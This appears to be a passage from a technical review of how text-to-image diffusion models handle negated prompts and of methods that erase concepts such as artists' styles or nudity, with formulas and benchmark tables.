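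These values all look close to zero, but the index understates real differences. Most of CLIP's scores fall between 0.58 and 0.63 whatever the picture shows, and the object detector separates the two pictures little better on average. If a model removes a lamp completely, the question-answering program's score might fall from 0.95 to 0.05, while CLIP's falls from 0.61 to 0.60 and the detector's from 0.66 to 0.65. The median of the three scores then falls only from 0.66 to 0.60, which gives an NSI of 0.06 for a perfect result. On its own, the question-answering program found average differences of 0.09 to 0.16.

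The human ratings are therefore more informative than the index. Nine annotators judged 300 representative pairs from FLUX.2-klein and from Qwen-Image. The target was still visible in 87.3% of the pictures whose prompts excluded it. The annotators counted 6.2% of the pairs as clean successes, with the target present in one picture and absent from the other, while the automatic labels counted 0.5%. The automatic labels matched the annotators' in only 42% of cases, with a kappa of 0.09, and the annotators also often disagreed with one another. We shouldn't read much into the exact percentages, but a rate near 87% is too high for these disagreements to reverse the main finding.

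Both models that people rated use language models as encoders, so a capable encoder doesn't guarantee that "no ambulance" removes the ambulance. These models score slightly higher on the index than Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses CLIP and T5. But Qwen-Image has no lead on prompts that negate with words like "no" and "not", where it scored 0.011 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.012.

Gautam and colleagues also looked for the opposite error, in which the target appears only when the prompt excludes it, and found almost no cases. This doesn't rule out that mentioning a lamp, even to exclude it, makes one more likely to appear, because their benchmark compares each exclusion with a prompt that asks for the target. To test this, they would have to compare "a desk without a lamp" with "a desk".

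### Rebuilding the text vectors

An exclusion can work better when it is translated into a description of what should be there. Park, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Negation without Confusion*, do this with a method called DeRO, which changes the encoder's output vectors and leaves both networks unchanged. Their main example is "a bakery without bread". They observe that models leave bread out of a room fairly easily but struggle to leave it out of a bakery, presumably because bakeries and bread appear together so often in the training data.

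For each prompt, a language model writes two sets of sentences. One set describes the scene as it should look, such as an empty bakery interior, and the other describes the unwanted content. The text encoder turns all of them into vectors, and a singular value decomposition finds the main direction of each set. Let $s$ be the direction of the wanted scenes and $b$ the direction of the unwanted ones, both of length one. If $P_S$ and $P_B$ keep only the part of a vector along $s$ or $b$, and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, DeRO replaces the prompt's vector $x$ with

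$$\hat{x} = (I-P_B)P_S\,x + P_S(I-P_B)\,x$$

The method takes the part along the wanted direction and removes the unwanted direction from it. It then adds a version with the two operations in reverse order, which is meant to restore the visual style. With $c = s\cdot b$, the formula works out to

$$\hat{x} = \big(2\,s\cdot x - c\,b\cdot x\big)\,s - c\,(s\cdot x)\,b$$

If the method follows the formula literally, every new vector is a combination of $s$ and $b$, and the user's prompt determines only the amount of each. Most of the content therefore comes from the sentences the language model wrote. The new vector also generally keeps a component along the unwanted direction $b$, because $b\cdot\hat{x} = c\,(s\cdot x - c\,b\cdot x)$ is generally not zero. For example, if $c = 0.6$, $s\cdot x = 0.8$ and $b\cdot x = 0.7$, the component along $b$ falls from 0.7 to about 0.23.

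Park, Singh and colleagues tested DeRO on 480 prompts with exclusions, using TIFA, which scores each image from 0 to 1 based on a vision model's answers to questions about it. DeRO raised the mean score from 0.460 to 0.595 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.512 to 0.610 for Stable Diffusion 3, and from 0.661 to 0.842 for FLUX.1. Without DeRO, scores varied greatly with the wording. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.950 on prompts with "nobody", perhaps because many of the scenes would have contained no people anyway, but 0.166 on prompts with "without". Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 scored only 0.250 on "without", even though both use T5.

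The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate comparison of the method's components, the complete version scored 0.556 on FLUX.1, lower than the 0.661 in the main results for FLUX.1 without the method. The results for artists also vary between models. Similarity to prompts that name van Gogh fell from 0.743 to 0.339 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.732 to 0.581 for FLUX.1. For SDXL, it rose from 0.607 to 0.721, but the same two numbers appear in the column for prompts without his name, so one pair may be a misprint.

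None of the models in these experiments uses a language model as its encoder. The experiments do suggest that a denoiser can draw a bakery without bread when its text vectors describe an empty bakery. In that case, neither the encoder nor the denoiser has to process the negation in "without".

### Instructions that do reach the picture

Language-model encoders respond to some instructions. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) studied the system prompts of SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image, which instruct the encoder to attend to details such as colour, quantity and spatial relations. A system prompt comes before the user's words, so it can change the vector of every one of them.

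For 256 neutral prompts such as "A botanist", removing the default system prompt weakened the vectors' association with gender. With the system prompt, the vectors' cosine similarity was 0.712 to male terms and 0.682 to female terms. Without it, the similarities were 0.705 and 0.692, so the gap narrowed from 0.030 to 0.013.

They also had the language model continue from these prompts in words, and the continuation matched the generated image's demographic attributes in 64% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if the texts and images each independently showed a man three times out of four, they would agree on gender 62.5% of the time.

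Changing the system prompt and measuring the images is a better test. Park, An and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and had a vision-language model classify the people by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. Their bias score is 0 when the images are spread evenly over the categories and 1 when the skew is greatest. It excludes any attribute the user specified. The scores on the neutral prompts were as follows.

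| What the encoder receives | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| General fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Instruction written without seeing the user's prompt | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| FairPro, an instruction written for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |
| Default system prompt, user's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |

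FairPro, the paper's own method, uses the language model that serves as the encoder. The model first identifies which stereotypes the prompt might bring up and writes an instruction for that prompt. It then encodes the instruction followed by the user's unchanged prompt. The denoiser's weights stay the same, so any change in the pictures must come from the text vectors. Writing the instruction makes generation take 1.05 times as long for Qwen-Image and 1.23 times as long for SANA. GenEval scores hardly changed, though the similarity between image and prompt fell from 0.275 to 0.262 for SANA on the neutral prompts.

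Removing the default system prompt made little difference, so that prompt explains only a small part of the skew. A general fairness instruction made the images slightly more skewed in both models, whereas FairPro's instruction, which is tailored to the user's prompt, made them less skewed. This contrast matters more for concept removal. A tailored instruction can mention women, older people or particular ethnicities, and these words have visual content that can alter the vectors after them. The encoder may be passing on this content without treating the sentence as a command, and the bias scores don't separate this effect from following the instruction.

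"Forget van Gogh" is a harder case than FairPro's. FairPro varies details that the user left open, such as a botanist's age, and is designed to leave explicit requests alone, so "a male art teacher" stays male. Forgetting requires the model to withhold something that the prompt names. The results therefore show that a written instruction can affect the image through a language-model encoder, but not that it can suppress a named concept.

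### Encoding an instruction and rewriting a prompt

People often say that language-model encoders "interpret" a prompt, which can mean either encoding or rewriting it. In encoding, the denoiser receives the language model's internal vectors, as in Qwen-Image and SANA. In rewriting, the language model generates a new prompt, and the text encoder receives only that. Some systems can do both. FLUX.2 uses Mistral Small as its encoder and, as Park, An and colleagues note, can also expand the prompt before generation.

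The difference matters a great deal for an exclusion such as "a wheat field at dusk, not in the style of van Gogh". If a language model encodes this sentence, the denoiser still receives vectors for "van" and "Gogh", even if the word "not" has altered them. If a language model first rewrites the sentence as "a wheat field at dusk", the text encoder never receives the name. Language models are good at carrying out such instructions in text, and even CLIP can encode the result.

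Rewriting works this way only if it removes the name. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a prompt that excluded van Gogh's style but still mentioned him, SDXL tended to draw him anyway. Gautam and colleagues' results fit this explanation. FLUX.2-klein's index was 0.058 for negation through word choice, such as "dirty" in place of "clean", and 0.027 for negation with "no" or "not". Prompts of the first kind often leave out the word for what should be absent, but some include it, such as one in which a tiger "is absent" from a jungle clearing. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the word.

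A rewriter can also remove too much. In an example from *SafeCtrl* (2025), a rewriter made an artistic prompt for Stable Diffusion 2.1 safe by making the people "fully clothed", but lost the original scene. This is a single example from a paper that promotes a competing method, but the problem is general. If a rewriter deletes the name from "a portrait of van Gogh", the user gets either a portrait of some other man or no portrait at all.

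It may also add things the user didn't ask for. When Park, An and colleagues had a language model expand neutral occupations into longer descriptions, it inserted details such as "his", "woman" and "late 40s". A rewriter that removes van Gogh's name from a request could similarly replace it with swirling skies and sunflowers, which the denoiser would still be able to paint. In the table above, rewriting the user's prompt also did little to reduce demographic skew. One rewrite turned "A doctor" into a "healthcare professional in diverse settings", which is more specific but doesn't specify who the person should be.

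### The encoder's share of the failure and the denoiser's

With CLIP, a substantial part of the failure comes from the encoder. The best evidence is the controlled comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which the same U-Net design scored higher on negation prompts with T5 or a good language-model encoder than with CLIP. The comparison changed only the encoder and how its vectors were read, so a denoiser trained on ordinary captions can make some use of "no" when the encoder represents it better. The NegationCLIP swap doesn't contradict this, because its denoiser wasn't trained on the new vectors.

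With T5 or a language model, the division is harder to establish. Language models handle negation imperfectly even when they answer in words. Elfatairy and colleagues tested several vision-language models with questions about the forbidden properties in their labelled images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the same family as Qwen-Image's encoder, was right 72.4% of the time on positive questions ("is the bench wooden?") and 59.7% on negated ones ("is the bench non-wooden?"). The much larger Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 80.4% to 72.1%. Some of the information about "not" may therefore already be missing or hard to use in what the encoder passes to the denoiser.

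But training favours drawing a forbidden object even when the encoder represents the negation well. Nearly every training image whose caption contains "red" shows something red, so drawing red whenever the word's features appear in the text vectors almost always lowers the denoiser's training loss. This shortcut would raise the loss only on the rare captions that name something absent. This would explain why FLUX.2-dev follows positive statements well but fails most negated ones.

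None of these studies tests that explanation directly. A researcher could train the same denoiser twice with the same frozen encoder, once on ordinary captions and once with accurate negated captions added. If the second version learned to leave things out, the encoder must already have been supplying enough information. Training a small classifier on the encoder's vectors to tell required properties from forbidden ones would take less compute. The classifier would have to work on objects and colours outside its training set, since otherwise it could succeed by memorising particular phrases.

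The evidence suggests that the denoiser causes much of the remaining failure in models with T5 or a language model as the text encoder, though nobody has measured how much. If so, "Forget van Gogh" would probably change the pictures from Qwen-Image or Z-Image more than it changed those from Stable Diffusion 1.5, but would not reliably remove him. A direct test should put the instruction in the system prompt as well as in the user's prompt, and compare the results with those from a prompt that never mentions him. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether instructions would work combined with light retraining, which could give the denoiser the examples of exclusion that its training captions lack.

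## Removing a concept inside the text encoder

An engineer who controls the text encoder can edit or retrain it, rather than give it an instruction, so that "van Gogh" no longer produces its usual vectors. The name might produce vectors close to those for "painting" instead. The denoiser is unchanged and can still paint in van Gogh's style, but an ordinary prompt no longer gives it the vectors that lead to that style.

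Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, give a mathematical reason why this can work. Let $R_{\text{target}}$ be the probability that the edited system draws the target for prompts that ask for it, and let $R_{\text{anchor}}$ be the same probability for harmless prompts. The frozen denoiser can tell the two kinds of prompt apart only by their vectors, so

$$R_{\text{target}} \le R_{\text{anchor}} + \delta$$

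Here $\delta$ measures how well a classifier can separate the two sets of vectors. It is the largest difference that any classifier in a sufficiently rich family can achieve between its flag rates on target prompts and on harmless ones. If no classifier can separate the vectors, $\delta$ is zero and target prompts produce the target no more often than harmless prompts do.

The inequality holds on average over a chosen set of prompts. It does not cover unusual wordings outside that set, which an attacker could search for, so the methods below still need testing against attacks.

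### Where CLIP assembles a name

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used causal tracing to find which part of Stable Diffusion to edit. They generated an image from a caption such as "A cat in the style of van Gogh", then added random noise to the name's input vectors, which spoiled the style. Next they reran the noisy version, restoring the output of one layer at a time to its original value. If this brought the style back, they counted that layer as causal.

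The only causal layer found in the CLIP encoder was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the name ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). The same layer was causal for objects, styles, colours and actions. In the U-Net, the causal layers were scattered and differed from one attribute to another, so a small edit is easier to make in the encoder.

The test may exaggerate how localised the information is. The noise enters at the bottom of the encoder, and attention can spread it to later tokens from the first layer, so restoring a single higher layer may be too late to undo this. Basu and colleagues' editing experiment, described next, is better evidence. The edit had the intended effect in the first layer but in none of the other eleven.

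Their method, Diff-QuickFix, changes a single matrix, the output matrix $W$ of that first attention layer. Let $k_i$ be the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the target's name, and let $v_i$ be what the original matrix $W_0$ puts out for the replacement. The method then minimises

$$\sum_i \|Wk_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W_0\|^2$$

The first term gives the target the replacement's output, and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. The problem has an exact solution, which a computer finds in under a second without any training images. With one target and one replacement, it works out to

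$$W = W_0 + \frac{(v - W_0k)\,k^\top}{\lambda + \|k\|^2}$$

The edit can also affect other words. For a word with the vector $x$, the output shifts by $(v - W_0k)$ times $k\cdot x/(\lambda+\|k\|^2)$. The output doesn't change for a word whose vector is perpendicular to van Gogh's, but if "Monet" has a similar vector at this stage, the edit pushes its output towards "painting" too. In Basu and colleagues' examples, the model can still produce Monet's style after van Gogh's is removed.

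Images from the edited models had lower CLIP scores with the removed concepts, and the reductions were comparable to those from two methods that fine-tune the U-Net. The edit was also used to update who the US president is. For images of the president, the CLIP score with Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score with Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

### Changing early weights to redirect late vectors

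Nudity is a harder target because no single name stands for it. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) tests Diff-QuickFix on 931 prompts from I2P, a public set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The share of images with detected nudity fell from 24.8% to 7.1%, but the CLIP score on COCO captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273. A more aggressive version, which trained the first block to send nudity-related prompts towards random vectors, reduced nudity to 0.75%, but the CLIP score fell to 0.187 and the model followed prompts badly in general.

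Lee, Kim and Hwang think this happens because the early layers hold partial features that many concepts share, while the later layers combine them into complete meanings. Their own method, HiRM, therefore changes weights in one place and sets its goal in another. It trains only the first block's weights, $\theta_1$, but it judges the result at the last block:

$$L_{\text{HiRM-R}}(\theta_1) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t^{(L)} - c\,\hat r_t\big\|^2$$

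Here $T$ is the number of token positions, $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's vector at position $t$ for a prompt that names the target, $\hat r_t$ is a random unit vector, and $c$ scales it. A second version, HiRM-S, replaces $c\,\hat r_t$ with the vector that a chosen anchor concept produces at the same position. For nudity, which has no obvious anchor, HiRM-S takes the vectors of a nudity-related prompt and subtracts a nudity direction estimated by comparing prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment".

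Neither version trains on examples of what the model should retain. To measure retention, Lee, Kim and Hwang used the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, which trains a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object. A classifier then checks the pictures the model generates. The figures are percentages, and higher is better in every column.

| Method | Target style absent | Other styles recognised | Target object absent | Other objects recognised |
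|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-QuickFix | 96.4 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 98.4 |
| HiRM-R | 95.5 | 89.3 | 93.2 | 98.2 |
| HiRM-S | 96.2 | 92.7 | 96.2 | 97.8 |

HiRM has no clear advantage over Diff-QuickFix, the one-second edit, for named styles and objects, but it does better on nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, HiRM-S reduced detected nudity on I2P from 17.8% to 0.66%, while the CLIP score fell from 0.315 to 0.306. Diff-QuickFix reduced nudity to 2.0%, with a CLIP score of 0.289. UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises its attack prompts against each edited model, succeeded 19.0% of the time against HiRM-S and 53.5% against Diff-QuickFix.

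Removing several concepts at once works less well. Lee, Kim and Hwang trained a separate HiRM module for each of six styles and averaged the weights. The combined encoder removed the targets in 88.3% of images, but the classifier recognised the other styles in only 65.6%. They attribute this to the plain averaging but haven't yet shown that a better way of merging fixes it.

### What takes the target's place

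HiRM-S needs somebody to choose an anchor. Liu and Mu (2025), in *Removing Concepts from Text-to-Image Models with Only Negative Samples*, do without one. Their method, Clipout, takes the target's embedding $z$ and makes many copies, each with a different random selection of entries set to zero. It then trains the encoder to make these copies dissimilar to one another, which reverses the usual aim of contrastive training. In simplified form, it minimises

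$$\mathbb{E}_{m,m'}\big[\text{sim}(z\odot m,\; z\odot m')\big]$$

where $m$ and $m'$ are random masks of zeros and ones and $\text{sim}$ is a similarity such as the cosine.

The masked copies of an embedding can't point in opposite directions, although Liu and Mu argue that they tend to end up that way. Each entry that two copies share adds its square to their dot product, so their cosine similarity can't be negative. The encoder can still lower the loss by concentrating most of the vector's length in a few entries, because a mask that removes those entries then changes the vector's direction completely. Under either account, training ruins the original embedding, and the objective doesn't specify what the model should draw instead.

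Liu and Mu taught Stable Diffusion a particular person under the made-up word "sks", using three common personalisation techniques, and then removed that person with Clipout. With DreamBooth, a face detector found no face in 94% of the images for "a photo of sks person", up from 6% before the removal. For "a photo of female person", the rate rose only from 0% to 3%. With the other two techniques, the detector found no face in 80% and 95% of the target's images, and in 11% and 14% of those for "male person". Clipout removed the person mostly by removing the face, which protects the person's privacy but leaves the user without a portrait of anyone. A made-up word is also easier to remove than a real celebrity's name, which shares features with many other names.

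Distorting Embedding Space (DES), by contrast, chooses a destination for every unsafe prompt. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, start from 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. For each unsafe vector, they find the safe vector $s^*$ with the lowest cosine similarity to it. They then subtract the direction of the word "nudity", $n$, to get the training target:

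$$t = s^* - \alpha\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls the size of the subtraction. One loss pulls the unsafe prompt's vector towards $t$, a second keeps safe prompts near their original vectors, and a third maps "nudity" to the vector of an empty prompt. Choosing the least similar safe vector is meant to make the removal robust, but the resulting image no longer resembles the request. In one of Ahn and Jung's examples, an unsafe prompt produced a painting of a fox.

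On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the number of body parts that NudeNet detected on I2P fell from 851 to 16, and most of the 16 were feet, bellies and armpits. The average success rate of four kinds of attack prompt fell from 78.0% to 0.52%. When the attacker had full access to the edited model, the average was 6.5%. The CLIP score on COCO fell from 26.46 to 25.52, and FID improved slightly. But by design, the second loss protects a safe prompt less if its vector resembles the one for "nudity". The edit is therefore most likely to worsen images for prompts about subjects such as swimmers or classical statues, and an average over COCO captions would hardly show this.

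DES also works on an artist's style. After Ahn and Jung replaced "nudity" with "Van Gogh" and trained on 1,600 prompts about him, an attack that had always succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded 2% of the time. They checked retention with FID, which doesn't measure whether the model can still reproduce the styles of other artists, such as Monet.

### Deleting the target's features

A sparse autoencoder offers a more selective way to change a vector. It is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, train one on the vectors between two blocks of the text encoder. For a vector $e$, it computes

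$$f = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b)\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the nonzero entries of $f$ are the strengths of the few active features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\hat e$ is the reconstruction of $e$.

To remove Bill Clinton, the method selects the strongest features at "Bill" and "Clinton", then excludes any that are also strong for a concept on a list of things to keep. The remaining features should be specific to him. The method scales them down and reconstructs the vector. Excluding shared features matters for nudity, because "nudity" and "person" probably share features of the human body, and removing every feature of "nudity" would damage "person". Removing another concept requires selecting more features but no further training.

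The reconstruction is never exact, so running every prompt through the autoencoder would slightly alter them all. Tian and colleagues use the reconstructed vector only when the reconstruction error $\|e-\hat e\|^2$ is below a threshold, and otherwise pass on the original. They found a clear gap in this error between 50 celebrities they wanted to remove and a comparison set of 100 other celebrities, 100 artistic styles and many COCO captions. One group of celebrities is unlikely to be naturally easier to reconstruct than another, so the gap presumably reflects the autoencoder's training data.

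Attackers might be able to exploit the threshold, because a strange prompt that the autoencoder reconstructs badly would pass through unaltered, even if it still led the denoiser to draw the target. But Tian and colleagues report that the method resists adversarial prompts. They also report that it removes celebrities, styles and explicit content with little effect on other concepts.

### Moving an edited CLIP into FLUX.1

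The simplest model to move an edited encoder into is one that uses a fine-tuned version of the same U-Net. Lee, Kim and Hwang put a HiRM encoder into a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned for more attractive pictures. In their examples, the dog disappeared while cats and lakes stayed as they were.

They then put the edited CLIP into FLUX.1 without further training. The table shows the percentage of images with detected nudity. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are sets of attack prompts produced by optimisation, while I2P's prompts are more ordinary.

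| Test prompts | Original FLUX.1 | CLIP edited by Diff-QuickFix | CLIP edited by HiRM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, short | 88.4 | 57.9 | 37.9 |
| Ring-A-Bell, medium | 87.4 | 51.6 | 39.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell, long | 87.4 | 64.2 | 44.2 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 25.4 | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| I2P | 4.49 | 4.44 | 3.23 |

Lee, Kim and Hwang say HiRM-R reduced nudity by nearly 50%, with the CLIP score on COCO unchanged at 0.308. The reduction was 49% to 62% on the attack prompts, but only 28% on I2P. They describe Diff-QuickFix's effect as limited, although it cut nudity by 27% to 52% on the attack prompts. It had almost no effect on I2P. Both methods worked far better in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where HiRM-R left at most 2.1% on any of the Ring-A-Bell sets.

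FLUX.1's architecture may explain why the effect is only partial, though this is an inference, since Lee, Kim and Hwang don't trace CLIP's output through the model. CLIP is the only text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but FLUX.1 takes only a pooled embedding from it. After the exchange, T5 still provides its usual token embeddings for the whole prompt, including the words that call for nudity.

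It is perhaps more surprising that changing the pooled embedding helps this much. One possible reason is that attackers typically create adversarial prompts by searching for text that produces the desired CLIP vectors. T5 may encode less of the intended content from such a prompt, so the image would depend more on CLIP's pooled embedding. Both encoders can encode the content of an ordinary I2P prompt, and T5 can convey it alone, which would explain the smaller reduction on I2P.

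The pooled embedding may also explain why HiRM transfers better than Diff-QuickFix. HiRM's loss includes the final vectors at every position, so it directly trains the end-token vector that FLUX.1 uses. Diff-QuickFix adjusts an early-layer vector at the target word, so the later layers must carry the change to the end token.

One could test these explanations by editing only CLIP, only T5, and then both, using the same method and prompts. Lee, Kim and Hwang tried a different combination, putting HiRM's edited CLIP into versions of FLUX.1 whose denoisers had been edited with other researchers' methods. With the ESD denoiser edit alone, the nudity rate on the short Ring-A-Bell prompts was 41.1%, and adding HiRM's CLIP lowered it to 12.6%. With the EraseAnything edit, the rate fell from 29.5% to 3.2%. In these cases, each edit stopped images that the other let through.

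### Editing T5 and larger encoders

A concept can still reach the image model through T5, so the obvious remedy is to edit T5 too. Ahn and Jung trained both of FLUX.1's encoders separately with DES, and the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 56.4% to 8.9% (their abstract gives 9.5%). They used different attack sets and detection settings from Lee, Kim and Hwang, so comparing the two results can't show how much of the improvement came from editing T5.

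Farashah and colleagues applied their method, TEA, to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which also uses T5 alongside CLIP. TEA trains a discriminator to tell the token embeddings of a target prompt from those of a matched harmless one, such as the same garden scene with the woman in a summer dress. At the same time, it trains the encoder to make the two indistinguishable, which is an attempt to shrink $\delta$ in the inequality above. A second loss keeps the harmless prompts near their original vectors. The average success rate of three attacks fell from 42.8% to 7.5%, and the CLIP score fell from 32.25 to 31.13. Placing the same encoders in FLUX.1 without more training also lowered the success rate of all three attacks.

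Retention was weaker for artists. Farashah and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, to see how much pictures changed. Removing van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 3.5 changed pictures for prompts that named him by 0.46 and pictures for prompts that named other artists by 0.26. LPIPS doesn't show whether the other artists' styles became less recognisable or only the compositions shifted.

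Larger text encoders take longer to edit, but editing them is still feasible. One pass through Ahn and Jung's training data took 45 seconds for the small CLIP encoder and 160 minutes for T5-XXL. Part of the difference arose because limited GPU memory forced them to keep some of T5 in ordinary memory. They estimate that better hardware would speed up the T5 edit by a factor of 1.5 to 8. Even with the eightfold speedup, one pass would take 20 minutes, though this is still far less computation than training a new image model.

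A brief search in October 2026 found no published removal method that edits a language model used as the encoder, as in Z-Image or Qwen-Image, though someone may well have tried it. Such an edit would probably raise problems besides the compute it requires. If the denoiser uses vectors from several layers, the edit has to remove the target from all of them, so changing only the last block won't be enough. In a system like FLUX.2, where the same language model can also rewrite prompts, the edit could make it worse at that task.

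Editing CLIP cannot remove a concept from Z-Image or Qwen-Image, because neither model contains CLIP. In models that do, the protection lasts only while the edited encoder stays in place. Lee, Kim and Hwang intend HiRM for services where the provider controls the model.

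## Removing a concept from U-Net models by guidance and weight edits

Engineers can also leave the text encoder unchanged and remove a concept later in the pipeline. Guidance methods subtract the concept's influence at each sampling step, while weight edits change how the denoiser responds to the concept's name. Researchers developed the best-known versions for Stable Diffusion's U-Nets between 2022 and 2024 and still compare newer methods with them. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD, Concept Ablation and UCE as baselines.

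### Negative prompts

A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. If $c_+$ is the encoded prompt and $c_-$ the encoded negative prompt, the sampler computes

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_-) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_+) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_-)\big) = s\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_+) - (s-1)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_-)$$

The negative prompt's prediction has a negative weight at any guidance scale $s$ above 1. At $s=1$, which means no guidance, the weight is zero and the negative prompt has no effect.

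A small example shows why naming a concept in this field works when writing "no X" in the prompt does not. Suppose two numbers describe how strongly a prediction pushes the image towards a wheat field and towards van Gogh's style. The empty prompt gives (0, 0), and "van Gogh" gives (0.2, 1). "A wheat field" gives (1, 0.3), because the model somewhat associates wheat fields with van Gogh. "A wheat field, not in the style of van Gogh" gives (1, 0.9), because the name has a large effect and "not" has a small one. With $s=3$, the results are as follows.

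| Prompt | Negative prompt | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheat field | Empty | 3 × (1, 0.3) | (3, 0.9) |
| A wheat field, not in the style of van Gogh | Empty | 3 × (1, 0.9) | (3, 2.7) |
| A wheat field | Van Gogh | 3 × (1, 0.3) − 2 × (0.2, 1) | (2.6, −1.1) |

Negating van Gogh in the main prompt triples his influence, while naming him in the negative prompt reverses it. The guidance formula already subtracts the negative prompt, so that field should contain "van Gogh", not "no van Gogh". Adding "no" has no effect if the encoder ignores it, and could make the sampler subtract the wrong thing if the encoder doesn't.

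The wheat field also fell from 3 to 2.6, because the prediction for "van Gogh" contains some wheat field. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman et al., 2026) likewise criticises guidance methods in general as too coarse to separate a target from similar-looking neighbours.

Negative prompts also work poorly when the user asks for the target outright. If the prompt and the negative prompt are both "van Gogh", the two predictions are identical and the formula returns that shared prediction, (0.2, 1). Guidance no longer amplifies the concept, but the sampler still moves towards it.

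### When the subtraction takes effect

In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how negative prompts work in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 sampling steps and plotting which parts of the image attended to each word. The parts attending to "glasses" matched a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the prompt, but not until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt.

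The delay occurs because the denoiser makes the positive and negative predictions separately from the same noisy latent, and the sampler combines them only by subtraction. The negative prediction can't correspond to glasses on a face until the positive prediction has produced a face. Over ten pairs of prompts with ten random seeds each, the relative strength of negative nouns peaked at about the fifth step. The relative strength of negative adjectives such as "ugly" levelled off at about the tenth.

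Ban and colleagues think objects disappear because the two predictions cancel at the same place in the image. In a successful example, attention reached a potted plant between steps 4 and 7, and the plant vanished. In a failed example, attention reached the right corner only at step 8, when the object was almost complete.

Subtracting an object too early can make it appear. When Ban and colleagues applied the negative prompt "glasses" during only the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that would otherwise have had none. They explain that subtracting an object's features from a blank background leaves a pattern with the object's outline, which later steps develop into the object. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) treats this effect as an advantage, since it can push a model towards unusual designs. Ban and colleagues show individual pictures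 and don't measure how often the effect occurs. To delete an object, they recommend applying the negative prompt in the middle of sampling.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

An operator who puts safety terms in the negative prompt takes that field away from the user and changes every picture, including harmless ones. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keep the ordinary guidance and add a separate term that should act only where it is needed. The denoiser makes a third prediction at each step, from a fixed text that lists unwanted content such as "hate", "violence" and "nudity". With $\epsilon_\varnothing$, $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_S$ for the predictions from the empty prompt, the user's prompt and the safety text, the method (SLD) computes

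$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,\big(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - \mu\odot(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)\big)$$

$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min\big(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S|\big) & \text{where } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for each entry of the prediction. (The published formula has a maximum instead of the minimum, but the paper describes clipping the factor at 1, which requires a minimum.) Because the scale $s_S$ is between 200 and 5,000, even a tiny difference brings $\mu$ to 1, so it works almost like a switch.

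If the prompt is again "a wheat field" and the safety text is "van Gogh", $\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S$ is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for the wheat entry. This is above the threshold $\lambda$, so SLD subtracts nothing and the result stays at 3. For the van Gogh entry, the difference is $0.3 - 1 = -0.7$, so SLD subtracts the full amount and gets $3 \times (0.3 - 1) = -2.1$, which reverses van Gogh's influence on the image.

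The switch finds unwanted content only roughly, because the entries of a real prediction don't stand for single concepts and a concept can push an entry down as well as up. Suppose the prompt moves an entry to −0.9 and the safety text moves it to −1. Both push it down by almost the same amount, but the difference of 0.1 exceeds the threshold in three of the method's four standard settings, so SLD leaves the entry alone.

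SLD also waits up to 15 steps before subtracting, so that the composition can form first. A momentum term strengthens the correction for entries where the correction keeps pushing in the same direction. Schramowski and colleagues tested four strengths on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts they collected for this purpose, generating ten images per prompt.

| Method | Images classified as inappropriate | FID on COCO |
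|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 39% | 14.43 |
| Safety text as negative prompt | 18% | not given |
| SLD, weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| SLD, medium | 19% | 16.90 |
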